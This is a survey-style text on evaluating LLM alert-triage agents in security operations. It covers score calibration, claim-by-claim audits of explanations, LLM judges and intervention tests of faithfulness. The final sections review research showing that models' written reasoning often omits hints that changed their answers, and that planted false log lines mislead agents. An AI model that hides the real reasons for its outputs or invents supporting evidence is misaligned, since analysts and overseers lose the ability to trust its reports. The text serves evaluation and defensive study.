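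The same reasoning applies when developers train a triage model with rewards. Canale used rewards under which closing an alert had the higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack was below 40%. In all six training runs, the model ended up closing more of the attack alerts of types it had not seen in training (43% to 86%, up from 36%). The rewards may be the reason, but Canale could not check this against the models' own probabilities because every fine-tuned model output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

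### Where the number comes from

**A stated number** is text the model generates. Any model can produce one, but the number may reflect the model's training more than the evidence. Canale's models always stated a confidence of 0.9 because every training example contained that number. As a result, the policy's confidence requirement never kept an alert open, and only its risk limit could.

**Token probabilities** come from inside the model. Before writing each token, an LLM computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the answer has to begin with "yes" or "no", a program can read both probabilities and compute

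$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This adds no extra model calls, but many providers don't give customers access to these probabilities. The score probably also depends on when the model answers. If it has just written a paragraph arguing that the sign-in was an attack, it will almost certainly answer "yes", and the score may reflect that paragraph more than the logs.

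**Agreement over repeated runs** is the share of runs that give a given verdict. If four of five investigations of the sign-in alert end in "malicious", the score is 0.8. Five runs use about five times as much compute as one and allow only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. If the travel office entered the trip under the wrong name, all five runs might dismiss the alert because of it.

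Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that the same model can be well calibrated by one of these methods and badly by another. They also note that the training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to harm calibration. They found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, so an SOC will usually have to measure calibration itself.

### Good ranking with few thresholds

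Suppose a team can read 1,000 of a day's 10,000 alerts, and 3,000 alerts tie for the highest score, 85. A threshold of 85 selects all 3,000, and a threshold of 86 selects none. If the team picks 1,000 of the tied alerts at random, it should expect to miss two thirds of the attacks among them, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

Sun and colleagues measured how common such ties are. They used 2,890 questions from three public datasets: general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other (MNLI), and yes-or-no questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA). Nine models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, answered the questions and gave a confidence with each answer. The researchers excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset because the model's output was often unreadable, which left 25.

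The stated confidences ranked cases well once converted to probabilities. Their normalised area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.80, though the weakest models scored around 0.41.

But the models used very few distinct confidence levels. The median was 6, with a range from 1 to 13, and in the median combination 58% of cases shared the most common level. GPT-5-nano gave practically the same confidence for every case. These counts treat a confident "yes" and an equally confident "no" as one level, because the study was about which answers to accept without review. An SOC that sorts alerts only by probability of attack would have at most twice as many levels.

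When the researchers asked for confidences with three decimals, the extra digits were mostly noise, and ranking became worse in all six combinations they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the value of about 0.62 that random scores would get.

Token probabilities gave more levels at no extra cost, but only two of the nine models made them available. Between 65% and 94% of these two models' answers had a probability above 0.99, so most of the levels fell in a narrow range near certainty. Rescaling the probabilities spread the levels out. This helps a team whose software only accepts thresholds in coarse steps, but it does not change the order of the cases.

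The most fine-grained scores came from asking ten smaller questions about each case and combining the answers with weights learned from labelled examples. The median number of score levels rose to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% of the total to 3%. This method took ten model calls per case and ranked cases better than the single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Similarly, in *MARS*, a score built from separate items was easier to inspect but usually less accurate than a direct verdict.

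It might be enough to ask further questions about only the 3,000 tied alerts, or to sort them by the importance of the machine involved. Sun and colleagues did not test either option. Between 62% and 66% of the cases in their datasets were positive, and they leave open how scores behave when positive cases are rare, as attacks are in an SOC.

### Stated confidence and agreement on threat reports

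Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, compared models' stated confidence with the agreement between their repeated runs on security text. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted the groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 reports about hacking campaigns and gave each item a confidence from 0 to 100. Qian also repeated each extraction five times and recorded the share of runs that produced each item.

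More than 97% of the stated confidences were between 80 and 100, although only 5% to 32% of the items were correct, depending on the model and type of item. For vulnerabilities, the ECE was 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement.

Agreement was also better than stated confidence at separating correct items from incorrect ones. On the 93 reports set aside for testing, the 30% of items with the highest agreement were correct more often than items overall, by 12 to 23 percentage points across all six combinations of model and item type. When items were ranked by stated confidence instead, the gain reached 10 points in only two of the six. Stated confidence did better than agreement only when GLM-5.3-Flash listed hacking groups.

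These accuracies are low partly because the reference answers list only the main items in each campaign, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, while GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 on average. Qian estimates that about two thirds of the wrong items were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack, and that only 1.2% had no support in the report. The models' stated confidence may have reflected whether the report mentioned an item, which it nearly always did, rather than whether the item belonged to the campaign.

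High agreement did not guarantee a correct item either. In the ranking of hacking groups, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong. In another test, Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, linking the campaign to an unrelated vulnerability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false link in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. Agreement on false items stayed between 0.50 and 0.90 because every run read the same sentence. An intruder who can write to a log could exploit this.

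### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate agent produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and that the agent escalates 95% of the attacks and 5% of the benign alerts. It escalates 95 attacks and 495 benign alerts, so the probability that an escalated alert is an attack is

$$\frac{95}{95+495} \approx 16\%$$

Five out of six escalated alerts are benign, though an analyst who hears that the agent is "95% accurate" might expect nearly all of them to be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. If one alert in 10,000 were an attack, as at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 0.2% of escalated alerts would be attacks at the 5% false-alarm rate.

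The same problem affects a probability score tested on a different mix of cases. Suppose a score of 0.85 is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the alerts are attacks. The odds of an attack at that score are 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. In an SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds at the same score fall to 5.7 to 99. That is a probability of about 5%. (This assumes that the attacks and the benign alerts in the SOC resemble those in the test set.)

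The security tests that measure calibration often have such a mix. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three LLMs and Jev, a model that returns a label and a confidence without writing text, on 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. The models saw only a summary of each email, with details such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors. Jev had the lowest ECE of the four, at 0.159, so even the best-calibrated system's probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. The confidence score of the detector for internet-connected devices had a much lower ECE, 0.041.

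LLMs are also overconfident when they write code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that code with a confidence of 0.8 or more was secure far less than 80% of the time.

No published study seems to have measured the calibration of an LLM's scores on real SOC alerts. Little evidence therefore supports the claim that a particular agent's score of 85 means an 85% chance of attack, unless the SOC has checked the agent's scores against its own cases.

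### Recalibration on local cases

An SOC can correct a score by comparing it with the outcomes of its own past alerts. It collects cases with known answers, records the agent's score *s* for each, and fits a function that turns scores into observed frequencies. A common choice is Platt scaling:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The labelled cases determine *a* and *b*, and the SOC then applies the function to new alerts.

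In *ConfTriage* (2026), a study in which an LLM helps judge whether lung nodules are malignant, Platt scaling halved the ECE of the model's stated confidence, from 0.085 to 0.042. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.1239 to 0.1230, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from cases the model could not tell apart. As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps alerts in the same order and preserves ties, so it would not help the team with 3,000 alerts scored 85.

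The most detailed evidence on differences between models comes from outside security. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human grades, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. But all 12 ranked the essays about equally well, and their correlations with the human grades ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. An SOC that compared models only by ranking would not notice such a difference until it applied a fixed threshold. The thresholds in *MARS* had to differ between models for a similar reason.

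Averaging repeated grades from one model made them more stable but left the bias in place. Correcting for each model's average error helped more. When that error was estimated from 10 human-graded essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 167, and with 100 it fell to 160. The small gain from using more essays suggests that a few dozen are enough to correct a constant bias, but much of the error is not constant. One harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 human-graded essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

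Recalibration also stops being valid when the provider changes the model. Sunkavalli found that essay grades shifted in all five comparisons between model versions, and the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points on average. After such an update, an SOC with a fixed threshold could suddenly escalate far more or far fewer alerts. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. An SOC could likewise check for shifts by rescoring a fixed set of old alerts after each update.

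Rerunning old alerts won't reveal changes in the attacks. Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of real files and tested it on files from the next eleven. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate produced rates of 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Qian likewise found that agreement still ranked items usefully on newer threat reports, but the old thresholds no longer fit.

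Getting enough labelled cases is harder in an SOC than in a school. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a random sample needs about 5,000 alerts to include 50 attacks. The SOC also knows the least about the alerts it dismissed, which it may never check again. If it recalibrates only on escalated alerts, it can't tell how many attacks received low scores. It would also have to investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts, which would use analyst time that the agent was supposed to save.

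## Audits of whether explanations match the evidence

Recalibration can correct a risk score, but it doesn't change the written explanation. An SOC can check whether the explanation matches the evidence just by comparing it with the records the agent read, without knowing how the model works.

### Checking one claim at a time

An auditor, human or machine, splits the explanation into individual claims and looks for the log entry or tool result behind each one. A claim is supported if a record confirms it, contradicted if a record conflicts with it, and unsupported if no record does either.

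Suppose the agent's searches for the sign-in alert returned these four records:

- **A (sign-in log):** The finance account signed in at 02:40 from a country it had never used before.
- **B (sign-in log):** A colleague's account had 14 failed sign-ins between 02:31 and 02:36.
- **C (mail log):** At 02:49, the finance account created a rule that forwards incoming mail. The log doesn't include the destination.
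- **D (travel record):** The employee has an approved trip to that country this week.

The agent writes:

> The account signed in at 02:40 from a country it had never used, after 14 failed attempts. Three minutes later, it created a rule that forwards incoming mail to an address outside the company.

An audit would look like this:

| Claim | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The account signed in at 02:40 | A | Supported |
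| It had never used that country before | A | Supported |
| It had 14 failed attempts first | B, but for a colleague's account | Unsupported |
| It created a rule three minutes later | C shows nine minutes | Contradicted |
| The rule forwards incoming mail | C | Supported |
| The destination is outside the company | None | Unsupported |

The evidence supports three of the six claims, so the explanation is 50% grounded. This figure depends on how the auditor splits the text into claims. If the auditor split the first claim into one about the account and one about the time, the same explanation would be 57% grounded. Grounding percentages are therefore hard to compare across studies that split text differently.

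*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do financial work, fixes the list of claims before the audit. The auditing agent may not merge, delete or reword them, and it has to mark each one exactly once. The audit also separately assesses whether the audited agent's records support a claim and whether the claim is true. For example, the claim about the outside address might be true even though the agent had no grounds for making it.

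### Invented, misplaced and missing facts

The outside address is made up. The 14 failed sign-ins are real, but they belong to a colleague's account. Real evidence attributed to the wrong account is easier to overlook than an invented detail, because an analyst who searches the logs for 14 failed sign-ins will find them. The agent in the university SOC made the same kind of mistake when it attached a real malware report to an unrelated machine.

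An explanation can also name the right machine and the right event but interpret the event in a way the logs don't support. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined published reports from OCR-APT, a system in which an LLM writes up suspicious activity on a computer. The reports described lsof, a standard tool that lists open files, as a sign of reconnaissance, data collection and possible theft. They described a routine package-backup script as an attacker gaining higher privileges and securing lasting access. Both programs ran, so an auditor who checked only for their names would mark the claims as supported. An audit has to check "lsof ran" and "an attacker was collecting data" separately.

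On two datasets, OCR-APT's reports placed only 3 of 16 and 3 of 7 known signs of the attack in the correct stage. Zheng and colleagues built a competing system and chose the examples, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often. The researchers attribute the errors to the model not knowing what is normal on the machine. This is plausible, since an lsof command is hard to interpret without knowing that the machine runs it routinely.

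Claim-by-claim checks can't detect missing facts. Without its three faulty claims, the explanation of the sign-in alert would be 100% grounded but would still leave out the approved trip. To find omissions, the auditor has to work in the other direction, starting from the evidence and looking for each item in the explanation:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant records mentioned}}{\text{all relevant records}}$$

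Records A, C and D are relevant to this alert, and the shortened explanation mentions only A and C, so its coverage is two thirds. Someone has to decide which records are relevant. The formula also gives the three records equal weight, although D, the omitted trip, is the only one that points towards an innocent cause.

Shortening explanations can cause omissions. *GARNET* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links alerts into a path and has an LLM remove every step that seems unnecessary. In one attack scenario, this lowered the false-positive rate from 1.4% to zero, but the share of true attack alerts that the system kept also fell from 81% to 55%. Some of the lost alerts may have been redundant. The researchers say their system gives analysts more explainable results, but they support this with a single case study and do not measure what the explanations leave out.

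Coverage also doesn't account for records that the agent never fetched. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose signed log lists three outgoing e-mails with attachments. The signature is valid, so nobody has altered the log, but the company's mail gateway shows four such e-mails from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or a person may have used the account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) states the general result that a record written only by the party under audit can't prove that nothing is missing. To find out whether the agent in the sign-in case overlooked something, an auditor has to search the SIEM independently.

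### Ratings of explanations for real attacks

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* presents AuditBench, a set of 51 recorded scenarios from Linux and Windows machines. Five models had to classify activity as an attack or harmless, or find one kind of attacker behaviour: moving to another machine (lateral movement), securing lasting access (persistence) or stealing data (exfiltration). They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

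The study rated this reasoning only where a model had correctly flagged an attack. For each scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a general description of the attack technique and the researchers' notes on what they had done to write a reference paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated from 1 to 5 how well that paragraph supported the model's explanation. The five models averaged 3.79 for classification, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement.

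When these models caught an attack, they usually described it fairly accurately. But the judge did not see the logs, so an explanation could get credit for a correct guess. It could probably also get credit for a textbook description of the technique, because the reference paragraph contained one.

The ratings also leave out every attack that a model missed. GPT-5 received a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement but found only 2 of the 24 instances. A model that catches only the obvious attacks can get a high explanation score because those attacks are probably the easiest to explain.

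### Explanations of false alarms

The ratings do not cover explanations of false alarms, which an analyst may see far more often than explanations of real attacks. In the classification task, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all ten attacks but also flagged 134 of 166 harmless log sections as malicious. Explanations of these false alarms would be hard to rate in the same way, because there was no attack for a reference paragraph to describe.

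The researchers read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, and checked the reasoning against the logs. The models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks in 18 of the 19 cases, and also pointed to the order of events in 17. In one case, a scheduled task named "clear_logs" ran a file named "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both took these names as signs of an attack, but the activity came from a part of the dataset that its publishers had labelled benign.

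In such a case, the task, the file and the order of events are all real, and only the conclusion is wrong. The analyst could not detect the error from a high grounding score. She would need to know whether the company's administrators normally run this task, just as she would need to know that the vulnerability scanner sets off port-scanning alerts.

The study gives no quality score for explanations of false alarms, and these 19 are not typical. Another 350 false alarms came from only one or two models, and the study does not analyse the explanations for those alarms. The researchers thought 4 of the 19 were hard to label without more context, for example because someone had disabled system integrity checks, which some security teams might want an alert for.

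### DeepFaith step by step

Phan and colleagues designed DeepFaith, which writes incident reports for an automated defence, to prevent unsupported claims as well as measure them. It works in four steps:

1. A program turns the defence's outputs into text fields. These contain the estimated stage of the attack, the important times, the links between programs, files and connections, and the reason for the chosen response.
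2. The program puts these fields into a prompt, with instructions to avoid unsupported claims. The prompt includes the defence's confidence in the attack stage, so that the model can write more cautiously when confidence is low.
3. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, writes a short report with a summary, a timeline and a reason for the response.
4. A checker splits the report into claims and calculates the share that match a fact in the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the model has to write the report again.

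The paper also gives a formula for penalising unsupported claims during training, but the researchers did not train the model with it. They approximated it with the prompt and the final check.

In the paper's worked example, an attacker steals a password from a workstation and uses it to reach a database server. The defence assigns 78% confidence to lateral movement and isolates the workstation from the network. The report scores 0.83 and passes, so if it contained six claims, the analyst would receive it with one of them unsupported.

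The researchers compared DeepFaith with a fixed template, a plain prompt and a prompt that asks the model to reason before writing:

| Method | Claims supported | Rate of invented events |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 21.4% |
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% |
| Reasoning before writing | 75% | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% |

The paper also reports that the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. Each number is 1 minus the share of supported claims, so this isn't a separate finding.

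The template copies values from the evidence into fixed sentences, so almost all its claims should match the evidence. It has the lowest rate of invented events of the four, but the other measure counts 28% of its claims as unsupported, even though the two measures define a mistake in almost the same way. They may use different denominators, or the checker may fail to match some of the template's wording to the evidence. If the checker is sensitive to wording, part of DeepFaith's lead could come from how it phrases its claims. Phan and colleagues do not explain how the checker decides that a claim matches a fact.

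No human judged whether the evidence supported the claims. The researchers compared the methods using the same measure that decides whether DeepFaith has to rewrite a report, which gives DeepFaith an advantage. Without the final check, DeepFaith still scored 0.86, so the check accounts for only a quarter of its lead over the plain prompt. But the plain prompt also seems to have received less evidence, since the paper doesn't list the estimated attack stage among that prompt's inputs. If so, any correct statement about the stage would have been a guess.

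The researchers tested DeepFaith on a company network they built, with automated attacks running alongside harmless activity. The evidence was other models' conclusions rather than raw logs, so a report could repeat those models' mistakes and still count as fully supported. The 200 reports in the error analysis all came from attack scenarios, so they don't show how DeepFaith would explain a false alarm.

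That analysis does show why audits should measure omissions as well as grounding. The template invented few events, but it had a 22.5% error rate for leaving out important evidence.

### When the cited passage does not match

A system can require the model to cite a passage for each claim instead of having a checker search for support. In the study of threat reports, Qian measured the evidence hit rate, the share of extracted items for which the text contains the evidence the model claimed. At the strictest threshold, a similarity of 0.95, the hit rate on the test reports was 0.235 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 0.371 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.396 for the larger GPT-6.1-Sol.

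The matching rule explains much of the shortfall in these figures, so the models did not necessarily make up most of their evidence. In one case, a model gave the standard name of a technique, "Spearphishing Link", and the sentence in the report read "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". A security analyst would probably accept that sentence as support, but it counts as a miss under the rule because it does not contain the standard name.

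The result also depends on how the program splits a report into sentences. In a trial on 30 reports, line breaks in the PDF files cut many sentences in half, and the hit rate was 0.046. After Qian fixed the splitting, the hit rate rose to 0.220, although the models had not become more accurate.

Qian estimates that very few of the wrong items were invented, though LLMs did the labelling behind this figure. A low hit rate therefore means that an analyst would often have trouble finding the claim in the cited sentence, not that the claim is invented.

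### What a quotation proves

If an explanation quotes the logs exactly instead of paraphrasing them, a program can search the logs for the quoted words and reject any quotation it can't find. A quotation that passes this check may still not support the claim it is cited for.

Suppose the sign-in log contains this note:

> Sign-in risk: high. Closed after the employee confirmed her travel.

An explanation that quotes "Sign-in risk: high" would pass the search, even though the rest of the note makes that rating much weaker evidence. The agent could also quote the entry for the new forwarding rule completely and accurately, then conclude that a thief is collecting invoices, when the entry proves only that the rule exists.

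Qian's experiments with altered reports show that models sometimes draw conclusions that a passage rules out. One test added a sentence that mentioned a vulnerability and explicitly marked it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the 45 cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%. A quotation from the added sentence would pass an exact-match check even though the sentence denies the link.

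After finding a quotation, the auditor has to read the surrounding text and decide whether the quotation supports the claim about this account at this time. *AgenticFinBench* requires its auditing agent to keep the quotations it relied on, so a person can repeat this step. A program can search for the quotation, but deciding whether it supports the claim takes judgement, and researchers increasingly give that task to another LLM.

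### LLMs as judges

An LLM judge can evaluate thousands of explanations, more than any SOC would have time to check by hand. But it also makes errors, which may resemble those of the models it judges.

In AuditBench, Gemini models wrote the reference paragraphs and did the judging, and two of the five models tested were also Gemini models. The judge does not seem to have favoured them, since it gave them 3.34 and 3.36 for classification and gave each of the other three at least 4.00. But a judge could also share the tested models' mistakes. At least four of the five models, which came from three companies, raised the same 19 false alarms. A judge from any company that also labels "clear_logs" as an attacker's task would approve an explanation that does the same. Most of the other false alarms came from only one or two models, so using a different model as the judge should still catch many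 mistakes.

Having a model check its own work is riskier. Qian asked both low-cost models whether the items they had extracted belonged to the attack in the report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the wrong ones that the report mentioned, so its answers were almost useless. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, accepting 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of those wrong ones.

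A judge may also give fluent writing higher scores. Neither the AuditBench ratings nor the DeepFaith tests checked for this. A test could give the judge the same claims in polished and clumsy prose and compare the scores. Tapwal and colleagues found that irrelevant labels affected LLM judges' rankings, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

Some evaluation criteria deliberately reward persuasive writing. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people who write, review or approve SOC reports and turned their standards into a checklist for LLM judges. It includes a clear and persuasive conclusion, concrete next steps and explicit assumptions. They report that an LLM using the checklist matched veteran practitioners' ratings more closely than earlier LLM methods did. This helps an SOC that wants more readable reports. But the judge can't check whether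 the logs support a stated assumption, because it receives only the report.

Comparisons with human ratings are the main protection against such problems, but so far they have been small. For AuditBench, two of the researchers rated 30 explanations. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.409. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.575. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a human rater, because its kappa may be higher only because a consensus is less affected by each rater's quirks.

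The judge was within one point of the consensus for 28 of the 30 explanations. This is weak evidence of accuracy if most explanations deserve a 4 or a 5, because choosing between those two scores at random would also usually be within one point. The judge's ratings were 0.2 points lower than the humans' on average, so there is no sign that it inflated the ratings overall.

Two LLMs from companies whose models were not under test produced Qian's labels, and a third settled the hard disagreements. No human checked the labels. The first two LLMs agreed on whether an item belonged to the attack with a kappa of 0.68, or 0.79 without the borderline cases. They agreed more closely than AuditBench's human raters, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and two LLMs can agree because they make the same mistake.

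A better test of a judge would use explanations with deliberate errors. Researchers could take a correct explanation of the sign-in alert, move the failed sign-ins to the wrong account in one copy, delete the trip from another, and count how often the judge notices. A random sample of 30 explanations is too small to test a judge this way, because if one explanation in 20 left out decisive counter-evidence, the sample would have a 21% chance of containing no such case.

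## Intervention tests of whether explanations report what drove the score

An audit can show that every statement in an explanation matches the logs, but it can't show that those statements are the reasons for the score. Suppose two agents both give the sign-in alert an 85% probability of attack and write:

> The score is high because the account signed in from a new country and then created a mail-forwarding rule.

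The first agent reacts to the forwarding rule, while the second, described earlier, gives a high score to almost any alert on a finance account. The explanation matches the logs in both cases, so an evaluator has to change the evidence to tell the agents apart.

### Keeping and deleting the cited evidence

Call all the evidence *x*, the part that the explanation cites *E*, and the rest *x* ∖ *E*. If *v* is the agent's verdict, the cited evidence is

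$$\text{sufficient if } v(E) = v(x), \qquad \text{necessary if } v(x \setminus E) \neq v(x)$$

In words, the cited evidence is sufficient if it produces the same verdict on its own, and necessary if the verdict changes without it. When the agent also gives a score *s*, the size of the change is more informative:

$$\Delta_{\text{keep}} = |s(x) - s(E)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{drop}} = |s(x) - s(x \setminus E)|$$

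If the explanation is faithful, keeping only the cited evidence should change the score little and deleting it should change the score a lot. For the two agents, the results might look like this (the numbers are constructed):

| Evidence given to the agent | Agent that reacts to the rule | Agent that reacts to the department |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only the new country and the rule | 0.90 | 0.30 |
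| Everything except the new country and the rule | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Everything, with "finance" changed to "engineering" | 0.85 | 0.30 |

If a score of 0.5 or more counts as malicious, the first agent's explanation passes both tests ($\Delta_{\text{keep}} = 0.05$, $\Delta_{\text{drop}} = 0.75$) and the second agent's fails both ($\Delta_{\text{keep}} = 0.55$, $\Delta_{\text{drop}} = 0$).

The test in the last row changes a detail that the explanation doesn't mention. This is the most direct way to expose a hidden reason, but someone first has to suspect that the department affects the score. The keep-only test shows that something is missing from the explanation, but not what it is.

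The model can also suggest the change itself. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes counterfactual explanations, in which the model edits its input so that its answer should change. Researchers then give the model the edited input and check whether the answer changes. For the sign-in alert, the model might replace the missing forwarding address with an internal one.

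### Six tokens from an industrial network

Kong, Youssef and colleagues ran all three tests on a security task in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Their system reads Modbus messages, which control software uses to read sensors and operate equipment in places such as power grids. A program reduces each message to six short tokens: its direction, the type of command, the device, the length, the time since the last message and an error flag. GPT-4o then labels the message normal or critical, with about 98% accuracy on each of two public datasets.

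The same model chose the label and explained it, but in separate calls. The first call returned the label, a confidence and a one-sentence rationale. The second call received the six tokens and the label, and copied out the tokens that supported the label. It had no access to the first call's computation, so it was justifying the label after the fact. The tests cover only the copied tokens, not the one-sentence rationale.

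| Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Label preserved with only the cited tokens | 95.64% |
| Label flipped after removing the cited tokens | 73.15% |
| – for messages labelled critical | 95.27% |
| – for messages labelled normal | 44.19% |
| Label flipped after the single change the model proposed | 23.43% |

The cited tokens mattered to many of the decisions, especially the critical ones. The lower figure for normal messages is unsurprising, because removing signs of routine traffic doesn't add anything suspicious. Some of the flips of normal messages may be side effects of the deletion, since a message missing its command type could look malformed and the classifier is instructed to treat malformed commands as critical.

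Kong and colleagues don't report results for removing the same number of tokens at random. Removing one cited token lowered the model's confidence by 0.084 on average, and removing three lowered it by 0.200. Three tokens are half of the message, so removing any three might often change the label. Without the random comparison, it's unclear how much of the 73.15% is due to the model citing the right tokens.

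The decisive evidence is also easy to identify in this task, because the classifier's instructions describe which kinds of command and timing are suspicious, and there are only six tokens to choose from. An agent investigating an alert may read dozens of log entries and several free-text notes, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often its explanations would report what drove its score.

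The model was much worse at saying what would change its decision. It could propose only one replacement, such as changing command type 129 to 3, and for some messages no single replacement may have been enough. Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the correlation between a model's size and how often its edits changed its own prediction was 0.87.

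Faithfulness also depends on the kind of explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) compared three kinds in a task where models judged whether a text was positive or negative. The most faithful were edits meant to reverse the judgment for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and texts with the important words blanked out for Falcon 40B. A good result for one model and format therefore doesn't carry over to another.

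### What deleting random text does

A study from outside security includes the missing comparison. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had two LLMs read the registered plans of 250 clinical trials and estimate the probability that each trial would end early. The models cited up to five pieces of evidence, with exact quotations. Shen then deleted the cited passages from each plan and asked for a new estimate. In a separate run, Shen deleted the same number of random passages, with a similar total length.

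He did the same for a statistical formula that adds up the weights of concepts found in the plan. The formula's explanation lists the five largest contributions, each with the passage where that concept was most active.

| Source of prediction and explanation | Change after deleting cited passages | Change after deleting random passages | Ratio | Same probability after deleting cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
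| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Formula | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0% |

For the two LLMs, deleting random text had 72% and 83% of the effect of deleting the cited evidence. The first column alone would make DeepSeek's explanations look more faithful than the formula's.

DeepSeek's probability did not change for 37% of the plans when all the evidence it had cited was removed. This figure may overstate how often the evidence had no effect, because the model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percentage points, so a small change in its assessment might not have shown up. An SOC would have the same problem with a coarse risk score.

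Between 16% and 19% of the LLMs' quotations could not be found in the plans, even allowing for small differences in wording. This is a grounding failure, and it also weakens the deletion test, because passages that are not in the plans cannot be deleted from them.

A middling result on these tests doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The formula's explanations list five contributions taken directly from its calculation, yet when deleting the cited passages changed its prediction, the change was in the expected direction only 79% of the time. One reason is that 42% of the cited concepts were also active elsewhere in the plan. The five contributions also made up only 38% of the total weight on average. On a second task, estimating the number of participants, the ratio was between 1.8 and 1.9 for the formula and both LLMs.

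### Hidden hints and edited reasoning

Much of the earlier research is about the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. For the sign-in alert, a similar cue would be a note in the ticket reading "probably just travel". If adding the note changes the verdict from malicious to benign and the explanation discusses only the logs, the explanation has left out a reason for the verdict.

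In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with dots, then had the model answer. On three of eight sets of questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks.

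This is consistent with the finding that larger models propose better edits. A model that can answer an easy question without writing out the steps may still be able to identify which words in the question matter.

Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates differed more by model family and training method than by model size.

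A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their thinking, but only about 28.6% of the time in the answer they gave the user. An analyst who sees only the final explanation could therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its hidden reasoning. These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement, though. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

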